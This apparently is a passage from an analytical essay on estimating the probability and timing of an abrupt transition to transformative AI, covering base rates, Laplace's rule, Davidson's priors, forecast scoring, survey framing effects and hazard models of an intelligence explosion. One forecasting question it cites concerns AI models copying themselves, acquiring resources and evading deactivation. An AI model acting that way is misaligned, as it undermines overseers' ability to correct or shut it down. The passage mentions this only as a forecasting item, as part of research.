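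Each new mode was more than a hundred times faster than the last. If the next one follows the pattern, the world economy will double every one to three weeks. Hanson estimated when this might begin by assuming that the industrial mode would last as many doublings as an earlier mode had. His dates ranged from 1963 to 2162, depending on the version of the model and the earlier mode he used, and several had already passed. When he refitted the preferred model to data from before 1900, it gave the industrial doubling time almost exactly but put the transition in about 2060 instead of 2020. Hanson concluded that such models predict timing less reliably than growth rates. The abstract of the later version, Hanson (2000), says only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century.

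To turn this history into a rate, a forecaster has to choose whether to count transitions per year or per doubling of economic output. Hanson suggests that the number of chances to discover a new mode may grow with the size of the economy, which would make doublings the better unit. The table contains two transitions in about 26 doublings, or one in 13. With a doubling every 15 years, the rate is 0.5% a year, or 5% over ten years. Counting by years instead gives two transitions in two million years, or one per million years, which would make a new mode practically impossible in anyone's lifetime.

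Two transitions are too few to estimate a rate precisely. Even if transitions happen at random with a constant chance per doubling, the 80% confidence interval runs from 0.14% to 1.4% a year. That interval also assumes that the growth modes were distinct. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* finds no strong reason for them to follow any particular pattern, and describes steady acceleration as a reasonable, though ambiguous, fit to the past. If growth did accelerate steadily, there were no separate transitions to count, and a forecaster would include the acceleration in the central component.

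The evidence doesn't clearly favour either reading. Hanson's growth modes had an average error of less than 2%, compared with 10% for his best hyperbola, but they have more adjustable parameters. The hyperbola also predicted infinite output in 2004. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds that growth fell well behind the accelerating trend during the 20th century.

Hanson's transitions are also abrupt only relative to the earlier growth rate. World output grew 37-fold between 1900 and 2000, which would have taken about 4,700 years at the farming rate. That growth easily meets the definition of an abrupt transition, even though it took a century. Nothing in the count connects the next growth mode to AI. Someone forecasting an economic milestone could use the 5% as a rough starting point, after allowing for other possible causes of faster growth. The 5% is of little use for forecasting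 a capability milestone, which may come years earlier.

### Seventy years without success

A different kind of base rate needs no list of past jumps. It uses only the fact that people have been trying to build AGI since about 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College founded the field, and have not succeeded. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule for such cases. Assume that each year has the same unknown chance q of success, and that at the outset every value of q from 0 to 1 was equally likely. After n failures, the values are no longer equally likely, because each now has a weight proportional to (1 − q)ⁿ. The chance of success in the next year is the average of q under these weights:

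∫ q(1 − q)ⁿ dq / ∫ (1 − q)ⁿ dq = [1 / ((n + 1)(n + 2))] / [1 / (n + 1)] = 1 / (n + 2)

After 70 years of failure, the chance of success in the next year is 1/72, or 1.4%. The chance of ten more years of failure is 71/72 × 72/73 × … × 80/81, which simplifies to 71/81. The chance of success within ten years is therefore 10/81, or about 12%.

In a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson pointed out that the same rule would have given the founders of the field a 50% chance of success in their first year and 91% within ten years. Ambitious research projects almost never go that well. The early results also depend on the length of a trial. With monthly trials, the chance for the first decade rises to 99%. Sevilla and Erdil (2022) propose a correction for this in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, but trial length now makes little difference for AGI. After 840 failed months,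 the monthly version gives 12.5% for the next ten years, almost the same as the yearly one.

A more serious problem for an abrupt component is that the result of Laplace's rule depends on how the event is described. The rule gives a 12% probability of AGI by any route. But neither a smooth route nor a jump has produced AGI in 70 years, so a forecaster could apply the rule to each separately. Each would get 12%, and the chance that at least one succeeds would be about 23% if they were independent. Splitting the event in two almost doubles its probability, and nothing in the rule determines which description is right.

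Davidson's remedy for the excessive optimism was to start from a more realistic chance of success in the first year. He called the results semi-informative priors, because they use a little outside knowledge about how long research takes. If the first-year chance is 1/N, the chance for the next year after n failures becomes

1 / (N + n/v)

The number v controls how quickly failures lower the estimate. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) illustrates this with a first-year chance of 1/100. After 100 years of failure, the estimate falls to 1/200 if v is 1, but only to 1/110 if v is 10. Davidson mostly used v = 1. Laplace's rule is the special case with N = 2 and v = 1.

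To choose N, Davidson looked at groups of comparable projects. One group was ambitious technologies that an established scientific field was trying to build. His 11 examples took a median of 75 years. He settled on a first-year chance of 1/300, with a plausible range from 1/1,000 to 1/100, and called all his arguments for these numbers fairly weak. With 64 failures by the end of 2020, the central value gives a chance of 16/379, or about 4%, for the 16 years to the end of 2036.

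Davidson then replaced calendar years with other measures of effort. If each trial is a fixed percentage increase in the total work done by AI researchers, the probability by 2036 rises to 8%. Using increases in the computing power of the largest AI systems raises it to 15%. Both quantities were growing quickly, so the coming years would contain unusually many trials. Davidson gave these three versions an initial weight of 30% each and left 10% for AGI being impossible. After he adjusted the weights for the failures so far, the combined probability was 8%. Other inputs he found plausible gave probabilities from 1% to 18%.

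That 8% estimate starts from the absence of AGI at the end of 2020. Updated to the end of 2026, the calendar-year version gives a probability of 10/379, or 2.6%, for the following ten years, and between 0.9% and 5.6% across Davidson's range for N. By design, the method does not account for how capable AI systems are. Davidson thought this made its near-term probabilities too high, since the systems of the time were far from AGI. Given the progress since then, it may well now make them too low.

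Like Laplace's rule, these priors cover every route to AGI, so they are alternatives to the whole timelines distribution. Using one as p in the mixture would count the smooth route twice.

### Waiting for a new paradigm

Scott Alexander argued in 2026, in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, that a new AI paradigm could come quite soon. He was replying to sceptics who think that today's large language models will never become AGI and that the field needs a new paradigm first. He relied on Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that we should expect something to last about as long again as it already has. The AI Futures Project applies the same rule to trends.

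Suppose that T₀ years have passed since the last paradigm, and let T be the time until the next one. The whole gap between them is T₀ + T. If the present is a random moment within that gap, the elapsed share T₀ / (T₀ + T) is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. The remaining wait exceeds t years exactly when this share is smaller than T₀ / (T₀ + t), so

P(T > t) = T₀ / (T₀ + t)

Alexander dates the current paradigm to 2017, when researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind large language models. The paradigm is therefore nine years old (T₀ = 9), which gives a median wait of nine more years and a 1 − 9/12, or 25%, chance of a new paradigm within three years. He dates modern deep learning to 2010, which gives a 25% chance of an equally important advance within about five years.

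The formula is almost the same as Laplace's rule. With very short trials, Laplace's rule gives n / (n + t) as the chance that n years without success will be followed by t more. The answers differ because one calculation starts in 1956 and the other in 2017. Alexander's list of landmarks also includes chain-of-thought reasoning in 2024, in which a model works through intermediate steps before it answers. Counting from 2024 would put the 25% point eight months away. The assumption that the present is a random moment is also doubtful, because people ask about new paradigms more often when a field is moving fast. Alexander expects a shorter wait than the formula gives, because the number of AI researchers has grown so quickly and AI will increasingly help them.

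Even if the dates are right, they are dates for a new paradigm, which need not be an abrupt transition. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT. Alexander argues that most of this time went into scaling up, and that companies could now shorten the delay by giving a new method enormous computing power immediately. But he also expects a new paradigm to take over where language models stall and continue progress at about the same rate. If he is right, new paradigms help keep the central trend going.

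The formula gives a 53% chance of a new paradigm within ten years. To get the probability of an abrupt transition, a forecaster has to multiply this by the chance that a new paradigm brings the milestone abruptly, which Lindy's law does not provide. If that chance is one in ten, the result is about 5%, and if it is one in a hundred, about 0.5%.

### The rates side by side

For comparison, the abrupt component of the running example gives a 4.3% chance of reaching the milestone within ten years. The table uses a constant annual rate for the AI Impacts and Hanson figures. For the others, it uses an annual rate that falls with each year without success.

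| Basis | Event | Next year | Within ten years | Assumption behind the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, all years pooled | Robust jump of 100 years or more in one trend | 0.02% | 0.2% | Ancient trends are as relevant to AI as modern ones |
| AI Impacts, average trend | The same | 0.1% | 1% | AI resembles trends that researchers picked because they looked likely to jump |
| Hanson | New mode of economic growth | 0.5% | 5% | Transitions have a constant chance per doubling of output, and two are enough to estimate it |
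| Laplace's rule | AGI by any route | 1.4% | 12% | Every annual chance of success was equally likely in 1956 |
| Davidson, calendar years, carried forward to 2026 | AGI by any route | 0.3% | 2.6% | The chance of success in the first year was 1/300 |
| Davidson, combined estimate | AGI by any route | – | 8% for 2021–2036 | His weights on time, researchers and computing power are right, and current capabilities can be ignored |
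| Lindy's law, Astral Codex Ten | Paradigm as important as the transformer | 10% | 53% | The present is a random moment between two paradigms |

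## Why a small probability is hard to assign

The ten-year figures in the table range from 0.2% to 53%. To derive a value for p from them, a forecaster has to decide which of the events resemble an abrupt transition in AI. There is no formula for this, so it takes judgement about an unlikely event, and even people who forecast well on ordinary questions have had little chance to test their judgement of such events.

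### Too few outcomes to learn from

Forecasters improve by comparing their probabilities with what happened. Suppose two of them answer the same questions about unlikely events, and one always says 1% while the other always says 3%. Under the log score, each earns the logarithm of the probability he or she gave to the actual outcome. If 1% is right, the first forecaster's expected lead per question is

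0.01 · ln(0.01/0.03) + 0.99 · ln(0.99/0.97) = −0.0110 + 0.0202 = 0.0092

The lead is small because the first forecaster loses 1.10 points when an event happens and gains only 0.02 when one doesn't. For an observer who started with no preference between the two, the total lead is the natural logarithm of the odds that 1% is the better forecast. Odds of 20 to 1 require a lead of ln 20, or 2.996, which takes about 325 questions.

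Even then the result depends on luck. In 325 questions the first forecaster expects about three events. Three or fewer give odds above 20 to 1, but the chance of that is only 59%. There is also an 11% chance of six or more events, in which case the record favours the forecaster who said 3%. The number of questions grows roughly in proportion as the probabilities shrink:

| True probability | Rival forecast | Independent questions for odds of 20 to 1 |
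|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 26 |
| 1% | 3% | 325 |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | about 3,300 |

Nobody has 325 resolved questions about abrupt transitions to automated AI research, and forecasting tournaments don't supply them. Nassim Taleb and colleagues had criticised Philip Tetlock's forecasting research programme as a tool for assessing extreme risks, and Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) reply that this was never its goal. The programme was meant to help intelligence analysts make better probability judgements, which required questions that resolve quickly. They add that they try to catch real events with few false alarms, while Taleb's camp accepts many false alarms in order to warn about systemic risk. A planner may reasonably side with Taleb and prepare for a 1% risk, but that preference isn't evidence that the risk is 5%.

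Long-range forecasts of rare changes can be scored, but only after years of waiting. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) analysed judgements from 1988 and 1997 that looked 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting nuclear proliferation, so expertise can help in forecasting rare changes. But the last of the 25-year forecasts could not be scored until 2022.

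One way to speed this up is to look for short-term questions whose answers bear on the long-term one. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this for the risk that AI causes human extinction by 2100. It brought together 22 people, some of whom put the risk at about 25% and the rest at about 0.1%. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, said in an interview (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*) that the best short-term question, with an answer due by 2030, would on average close only about one percentage point of the gap.

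One of the questions was whether an independent evaluator would conclude that the best AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and evade deactivation. A yes would have raised the sceptics' estimate from 0.1% to 1%, but they thought a yes had only about a 1% chance, so they did not expect to learn much from the question.

Smaller jumps are a better source of feedback because they happen more often. A forecaster could track 40 measures of AI progress and estimate each year how likely each one is to jump by two years' worth of progress. If the outcomes were independent, 325 questions would take about eight years. But the outcomes would be correlated, since one new training method can lift many measures at once. Even a correlation of 0.05 between outcomes in the same year would multiply the number of questions needed by 1 + 39 × 0.05, or 2.95, which would increase the time needed to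 about 24 years.

Large errors would show up sooner. Separating a correct 1% estimate from a rival estimate of 10% takes only 42 independent questions, or about three years of tracking, assuming the same correlation. The forecaster would still have to extrapolate from two-year jumps to the ten-year jump in the running example.

In *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, a post written with the institute, Morris (2023) describes another plan, which is to test forecasters in simulated worlds where the researchers know the true probabilities. Such a test could show whether someone can tell 1% from 3% at all, but not whether they know enough about AI to do so in forecasts about it.

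### Answers that change with the question

The institute has also found that how a question is asked can matter more than who answers it. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger et al., 2023) describes 169 participants, made up of 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, who are people with a record of accurate short-term forecasts. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave human extinction by 2100 a 6% chance, and the median superforecaster 1%.

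The institute asked 912 college graduates similar questions. They answered in percentages, and their median answer was 5%. In a follow-up, members of the same sample filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance" after seeing ten examples, such as tails on a coin toss (1 in 2), death by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million).

| Group and format | Human extinction by 2100 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 |
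|---|---|---|
| Experts, percentages | 6% | 3% |
| Superforecasters, percentages | 1% | 0.38% |
| Public, percentages | 5% | 2% |
| Public, 1 in X with examples | 1 in 15 million | 1 in 30 million |

The new format cut the public's median estimate by a factor of 750,000 for extinction from any cause and 600,000 for extinction caused by AI. By comparison, experts and superforecasters differ by a factor of six to eight.

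The follow-up changed both the format and the examples, so it can't show which change moved the answers. Seeing percentages may make people think mainly of numbers from 1 to 99, and reading about lightning may make them think of numbers in the hundreds of thousands. A commenter on the announcement proposed separating the two effects by giving one group rare examples as percentages and another group common examples as odds, such as a 1-in-6 roll of a die.

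The follow-up also did not cover the experts or superforecasters. An institute employee, speaking personally, expected a smaller effect among them, because superforecasters are more used to working with probabilities and most of the experts already had considered views. That is plausible, but as another commenter replied, a much smaller effect could still be enormous. If the new format lowered the superforecasters' answers by a factor of a thousand, their 0.38% for AI would become about 1 in 260,000.

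*Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) reports that people generally find "5%" less alarming than "1 in 20", and "1 in 20" less alarming than "10 in 200". This is compatible with the earlier finding, because these readers were judging a number that someone else had supplied. If frequencies feel larger, a person choosing a frequency to match a given level of worry will pick a smaller one. This effect seems unlikely to explain a factor of 750,000, though, so the examples probably account for much of the difference.

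Morris notes that people usually treat a very unlikely event as if its probability were zero, but overestimate the probability once someone asks them to think about it. Forecasters have to think about an abrupt transition to choose p for the abrupt component, so they may overestimate it. A forecaster who has just spent a week imagining breakthroughs has reason to suspect that p is too high, and one who has never considered them has reason to suspect that it is too low.

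The best available remedy is to ask for the same probability in several ways and revise the answers until they agree. A weight of 5% is 1 in 20, or 50 in 1,000. With the dates in the running example, it implies a probability of about 0.9%, or 1 in 110, that an abrupt transition brings the milestone within the next year. Someone who accepts 5% but finds 1 in 110 far too high has to change either the weight or the dates.

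A forecaster can also compare p with a known chance. The forecaster imagines one prize that pays out if an abrupt transition ever brings the milestone, and an equal prize for drawing a red ball from an urn in which 5 of the 100 balls are red. If the forecaster prefers the urn, p is below 5%, and the forecaster can remove red balls until the two prizes seem equally attractive. For much smaller probabilities, a commenter on Morris's post suggested choosing the order of magnitude first, say between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and then narrowing the range. These methods make a forecaster's answers consistent but can't ensure that they are accurate, and the choice of comparisons can bias the answers, as the lightning example may have done.

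### When the argument behind the number may be wrong

A forecaster may prefer to derive p from an argument, such as the low base rate of jumps in other technologies. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show why a very low probability from an argument needs correcting. The argument gives the probability of an event X on the assumption that the argument itself is sound. If A stands for "the argument is sound", the probability that the forecaster actually wants is

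P(X) = P(X | A) · P(A) + P(X | not A) · P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report contains a serious flaw, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it does. The chance that the report is flawed and the catastrophe happens is then one in a million, a thousand times the report's estimate. If the catastrophe did happen, the report was probably flawed.

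One in a thousand is a generous allowance for error. In the medical literature, the formal retraction rate was about 6 in 100,000 papers, but a statistical model suggested it would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many serious flaws never lead to a retraction. Ord and colleagues divide the possible failures into three kinds:

- The calculation may contain a mistake. A random sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* had errors in roughly 11% of its statistical results, largely from rounding and transcription.
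- The model may leave out something important. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had neglected the contribution of lithium-7.
- The underlying theory may be inadequate. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old before anyone knew that radioactive decay heats it.

Particle physics has an example of a tiny estimate that rests on a long argument. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in New York, an influential analysis put the risk that it would destroy the Earth by creating "strange matter" below 2 in a billion per year. The analysis had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error was 0.3%, over a million times the estimated risk. After the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the argument. It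 treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, but observers on any planet would find that their own planet had survived.

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) describes an even more extreme estimate, given by a physicist at a conference in Oxford. He or she put the probability of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider below 10⁻⁴⁰, but no human argument is reliable enough to support a probability that small.

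The same correction applies to p. Pooling all of AI Impacts' trends gave a 0.2% chance of a large robust jump within ten years. Suppose a forecaster sees a 20% chance that this record is a poor guide to AI, and would then give an abrupt transition a 10% chance. The result is

0.8 × 0.2% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.2%

Over 90% of this estimate comes from the possibility that history is a poor guide. Doubling the chance of that would raise the estimate to 4.1%, whereas doubling the historical rate of jumps would add less than 0.2 percentage points. A forecaster with these numbers would gain more from studying whether AI resembles other technologies than from counting their jumps more carefully.

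The method's weakness is that both inputs to the second term are guesses, and P(X | not A) is usually the harder one to estimate. Ord and colleagues accept this but think even crude values are better than an implicit zero. They also apply the argument to their own paper. Even if there were a 90% chance that they were wrong and the report's estimate of one in a billion should stand, the 10% chance that they were right would raise the estimate to about one in ten million.

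A small probability is easier to justify with several independent arguments. If two arguments for the same conclusion each have a 10% chance of being flawed, and their flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is 1%. A later safety study of the Large Hadron Collider took this approach, using three arguments about black holes, each needed only if the previous ones failed. Arguments for a low probability of an abrupt AI transition are seldom so independent. One cites the historical rarity of jumps, and another the tendency of well-funded fields to advance gradually. Both rely on AI resembling earlier technologies, so both could fail if it doesn't.

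### Which way model error should push

In *Probing the Improbable*, allowing for error raises the probability, but an allowance that Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project made in December 2025 moved his forecast later. With his settings, the group's model gave a median of late 2030 for full coding automation. He changed this to mid-2032, mainly to account for unknown limitations and mistakes in the model and for possible shortages of training data that the model left out. He also moved the 90% quantile from 2062 to 2085.

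His experience with the group's previous model supported a delay. That model had predicted a superhuman coder in December 2028, but he distrusted it and chose 2030. By late 2025 he thought 2030 looked more accurate. But the milestone had not arrived, so he was only comparing one forecast with another, and during 2026 the group's dates moved sharply earlier again. His colleague Daniel Kokotajlo said he didn't immediately know whether his overall view should be more or less bullish than the model's output.

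Allowing for error in a model raises a probability near zero, because nearly any alternative model would give the event a higher one. It likewise lowers a probability near 100%. A median sits at 50%, where the error could go in either direction, so the forecaster needs a specific reason to move it earlier or later. Lifland had one in the data bottleneck, and projects often run late because of unforeseen obstacles.

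Both corrections can occur in a single forecast. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the model behind the running example's central component is unsound. In that case the forecaster falls back on a much wider lognormal, with a median of 20 years and an 80% interval of 2 to 200 years. This general loss of confidence raises the probability of arrival within one year from 0.06% to 1.0% and moves the median from 10 years to 10.6.

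That 1.0% is almost the same as the first-year probability in the running example with the abrupt component included. If the forecaster distrusts the model partly because it omits breakthroughs, then using both an allowance for model error and an abrupt component counts those breakthroughs twice. In that case, the allowance should cover only other failures, such as bad data or a mistaken growth rate.

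### Why informed people disagree

Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies AI designs modelled on the brain, thinks a sudden shift is likely because he doesn't expect large language models to scale to superintelligence. Superintelligence would then have to come from another kind of AI, and the trends that forecasters extrapolate would be little help in predicting it. He complains that most AI safety researchers admit the possibility of a new paradigm when asked directly, then answer every other question as if none were coming.

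Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, has compared AI to a nuclear pile approaching criticality. Suppose each improvement that an AI makes to itself leads, on average, to k further improvements. If k is below 1, a single improvement leads to an average total of 1/(1 − k) improvements, including itself, which is 10 when k is 0.9 and 100 when k is 0.99. If k is above 1, the chain can grow without limit, so a gradual rise in k could have a sudden effect. Unlike Byrnes's argument, this one overlaps with the feedback loops that some central components already include.

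Paul Christiano argues that many people work on a goal if it is obviously valuable, and that most progress is gradual in fields with a lot of spending. He thinks anyone who expects AI to be an exception needs a specific reason. The physics of chain reactions made nuclear weapons an exception, but he doesn't think the criticality argument is a good reason to expect the same of AI.

A critic replied that this depends on how broadly one defines a field. Flight as a whole was a fairly crowded field when the Wright brothers succeeded, because people were working on balloons and airships, but few were working on heavier-than-air machines. An AI breakthrough might likewise come from a neglected area. Christiano answered that a new approach usually starts out worse than the existing one, and that in a large field people notice it and invest in it well before it catches up. Observers would then see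 two continuous curves approaching each other and could estimate when they will cross.

The critic accepted that a new idea often begins as only a slight improvement, but thought that turning an idea into a working system takes less time in software. It might take even less for a dangerous AI, which wouldn't need a user interface or customers. So the critic and Christiano largely disagree about how much warning forecasters would get of a new approach. On Christiano's view they would probably get years, and could then move the central component of their forecast. The abrupt component covers an approach that arrives with almost no warning.

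Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, also expects mostly continuous progress. He thinks computing power drives much of it, and that a poor version of a technology usually comes before a good one. He also counts the huge investment already made in AI as evidence of about 2 to 1 for the gradual theory, because that theory gives a reason to expect such investment and the theory that a small team will suddenly produce superintelligence does not. Someone who had given the sudden theory a 10% chance would lower it to 5.3%, as odds of 1 to 9 become 1 to 18.

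These people have put numbers on their views, but the numbers describe different events:

| Source | Probability | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt | about 3% | A small team with less computing power than 32 H100s (a widely used AI chip) takes a system from unimpressive to superintelligent in under two weeks, before a better-resourced group builds powerful AI and while others are not holding back |
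| Greenblatt | about 10% | A sudden advance worth at least two years of AI progress, before AI can fully automate AI research |
| Another forum comment | about 10% | An algorithmic breakthrough over about a month leads to very powerful AI, starting from well below that level |
| Christiano | about 30% | World output doubles within one year before it has doubled within four |
| Christiano | 10–20% | The more extreme kind of sudden change that Yudkowsky imagines |

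The 3% and the 10% are therefore compatible. Greenblatt's 3% requires a tiny team, two weeks and superintelligence, so it excludes an abrupt transition inside a large company. His 10% covers far more, including jumps that would leave the milestone years away. In the running example, the jump has to be worth about ten years of progress, so his 10% is closer to a ceiling on p than to an estimate of it. The month-long breakthrough is the nearest match if "very powerful AI" means an AI that can do research unaided. The same comment gives about 40% for very powerful AI emerging less than a year after a shift in methods that made progress substantially faster. Whether that counts as abrupt depends on how much faster progress became.

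Greenblatt also says that his 3% isn't stable on reflection, and that he would go slightly higher in a formal forecast out of deference to people who disagree. More discussion may not resolve the disagreement. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of debate in the tournament, with incentives to share good arguments, did not materially change the views of either specialists or generalists. Participants in the institute's smaller study spent 50 to 100 hours on the subject and, in Karger's view, understood each other's arguments, but they hardly converged.

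The two groups in the smaller study disagreed partly about timing. The sceptics' probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 250 times lower than the other group's. When the question covered the next 1,000 years and a wider set of disasters, the sceptics said 30% and the other group said 40%. Two people who seem to disagree about p may likewise agree that an abrupt transition will probably come but disagree about which century. Asking separately how likely the transition is and when it would happen reveals this.

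### Combining the answers

Suppose that three forecasters have settled on the same event and still give 0.1%, 3% and 30%. The arithmetic mean is 11.0%. Another common rule converts each probability to odds, p/(1 − p), takes the geometric mean, and converts back:

(0.00100 × 0.0309 × 0.429)^(1/3) = 0.0237

These odds correspond to a probability of 2.3%, about a fifth of the arithmetic mean. The two rules respond to different answers:

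| Three answers | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, 3%, 30% | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| 0.1%, 3%, 60% | 21.0% | 3.5% |
| 0.01%, 3%, 30% | 11.0% | 1.1% |
| 1 in 15 million, 3%, 30% | 11.0% | 0.1% |

The arithmetic mean depends almost entirely on the highest answer, which supplies 30 of the 33.1 points in the first row. It is almost the same whether the sceptic says 0.1% or 1 in 15 million. The geometric mean of odds differs greatly between those two answers, which is a drawback when the format of the question alone can produce such differences. A single answer of zero also makes this mean zero, and some superforecasters in the institute's tournament answered zero to extinction questions.

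An advantage of the geometric rule is that it handles new evidence consistently. If everyone accepts Greenblatt's 2-to-1 evidence for gradual progress, each forecaster's odds of an abrupt transition halve, and so do the pooled odds. With the arithmetic mean, the result depends on the order of the steps, since averaging before updating gives 5.8% and updating before averaging gives 6.4%.

If the three answers represent rival accounts of how AI develops, and each has a one-in-three chance of being right, the arithmetic mean follows from the law of total probability. The geometric rule is more natural if the answers are three noisy readings of the same evidence, but rival accounts better describe a dispute like the one between Byrnes and Christiano. Equal weights are still a strong assumption. Someone who gives the 30% view a one-in-ten chance of being right, and splits the rest equally between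 the other two, gets 0.45 × 0.1% + 0.45 × 3% + 0.1 × 30%, or 4.4%.

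## When an abrupt transition would come

The weight on the abrupt component covers every future date, and F_abrupt determines how much of that weight falls early. Two forecasters who both give the component a weight of 5% can therefore differ thirteenfold on the chance that a jump brings the milestone within a year. To choose F_abrupt, a forecaster needs some idea of what would cause the transition. A lucky discovery could come next month, but a transition set off by AI systems doing research can't come until those systems are good at research.

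### A discovery that could come at any time

Suppose the transition depends on an idea that someone might have at any time, and no trend shows it getting closer. The natural choice is then a constant hazard rate λ, which gives the exponential distribution of the running example, F_abrupt(t) = 1 − e^(−λt). After five years without the idea, the expected remaining wait is as long as it was at the start. (Under Lindy's law, by contrast, it grows.)

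People usually state such a hazard as a yearly probability. If the chance is q each year, the chance of n years without a transition is (1 − q)ⁿ, so 1% a year gives 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%, over ten years. The result is below 10% because the transition can come in a later year only if it hasn't already happened. The gap widens for larger probabilities, so a 50% chance over ten years corresponds to 6.7% a year, not 5%. The hazard rate is slightly higher than the yearly probability, so the running example's rate of 20% a year gives an 18.1% chance in one year.

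A forecaster who puts the chance of an abrupt transition at 1% a year must also decide how long that rate will last. In the running example, the chance is also about 1% in the first year, but over ten years it is 4.3%, compared with 9.6% if the rate stayed at 1%. The example gives the abrupt scenario a weight of only 5%, so each year without a transition makes it more likely that no abrupt one is coming. Leaving the smooth route aside, the hazard rate of an abrupt arrival falls from 1% a year to about 0.4% after five years and 0.14% after ten.

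A base rate can't determine p and λ separately, because a frequency of 1% a year fixes only their product. A weight of 20% with a hazard rate of 5% a year has the same product as the running example. It gives nearly the same chance for the first year but a different chance over ten years, 7.9%.

The exponential distribution also assumes that only one breakthrough is missing. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, instead assumes that transformative AI requires several technical breakthroughs, each with some chance of happening each month. He treats the number of breakthroughs and the monthly chance as uncertain, and fits the resulting distribution of arrival dates to forecasts by Ajeya Cotra and the forecasting platform Metaculus. His distribution therefore covers every route to AI, but a forecaster can model the abrupt component alone in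 the same way.

If the transition needs three breakthroughs in a row, each with a mean wait of 20 months, the mean total wait is five years. The chance of all three happening within the first year is only 2.3%, compared with 18.1% for a single breakthrough with a mean wait of five years. By the end of year five, the chances are closer, at 58% for three breakthroughs and 63% for one.

### A hazard that rises with capability

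A transition set off by AI doing AI research is much less likely today than it will be once AI systems are better at research. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, write that the productivity gains from automation have not yet reached the level needed to start one, but newer systems are probably getting close. The chance that a transition starts in a given year, if none has started before, should therefore depend on how capable AI systems are by then, not on the date itself.

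Let x be the capability level, with 0 for today and 1 for the milestone, on a scale that smooth progress climbs at a steady pace. Papers on catastrophic risk from AI already use hazards of this kind, and the mathematics carries over to the arrival of a milestone. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, separates the danger of each month spent at a capability level from the danger of each step to a higher one. For an abrupt transition, this gives

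h(t) = s(x) + u(x) · dx/dt

The first term covers systems already in use, which might make a breakthrough in any month. The second covers the training of better systems, any of which might be far more capable than expected. If progress stopped, the second term would fall to zero but the first would not. The probability of a transition by time t is 1 − e^(−H), where H is the hazard accumulated by then. For example, a hazard of 0.01 a month accumulates to 0.12 over a year and gives a probability of 11%.

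To show how this affects the dates, suppose that only the second term matters. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) uses a hazard per unit of capability of the form a · e^(cx). A single judgement fixes c, namely how much of the total hazard lies in the upper half of the capability range. If the forecaster puts that share at 90%, c is 2 ln 9, or 4.39, and a small step is 81 times as risky just before the milestone as it is today. When the total hazard is small, the chance that a transition has happened by level x, given that one happens before the milestone, is

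G(x) = (81^x − 1) / 80

If an abrupt jump occurs, the probability that it has happened by a given point is 0.7% a tenth of the way to the milestone, 10% halfway there, and 50% at 85% of the way. The median jump therefore comes after 8.5 years if smooth progress would take ten years to reach the milestone, and after 3.4 years if it would take four. The jump falls near the central estimate's dates because it requires almost the same capabilities as the milestone.

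The central date is uncertain, so the forecaster has to average over it. Doing this with the running example's central component gives the last row of the table.

| Abrupt component | Within 1 year | Within 5 years | Median | Added to the first-year forecast at p = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard, mean 5 years | 18.1% | 63% | 3.5 years | 0.91 points |
| Three breakthroughs, mean 5 years | 2.3% | 58% | 4.5 years | 0.12 points |
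| Hazard rising with capability | 1.4% | 29% | 7.7 years | 0.07 points |

The chance of a jump in the first tenth of the climb depends heavily on how steeply the hazard rises. Nobody has measured what share of the hazard lies in the upper half of the range, but if it were only 60%, that chance would be 6.8% instead of 0.7%.

A late jump also saves little time. On a ten-year path, a jump at x = 0.85 brings the milestone forward by only a year and a half compared with smooth progress, so it barely qualifies as an abrupt transition. It could still matter a great deal for a later milestone, such as superintelligence.

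If capability is too hard to measure, the hazard can depend on an input such as computing power, as in one version of Tom Davidson's semi-informative priors. Sarma and colleagues report that his framework's central estimates range from mid-century under its basic assumptions to as early as the 2030s when it accounts for rapid growth in computing power.

### The feedback equation

An intelligence explosion has its own timing, because each improvement in AI speeds up the next. Chan and colleagues start from an equation that economists use for the growth of ideas:

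dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

A is the quality of AI software and E is the amount of research labour. Here λ is not a hazard rate but measures how much extra labour helps, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Once AI does all the research, better software supplies proportionally more labour, so E = kA. Substituting this gives

dA/dt = c · A^(1+ε), with ε = λ − β and c = k^λ

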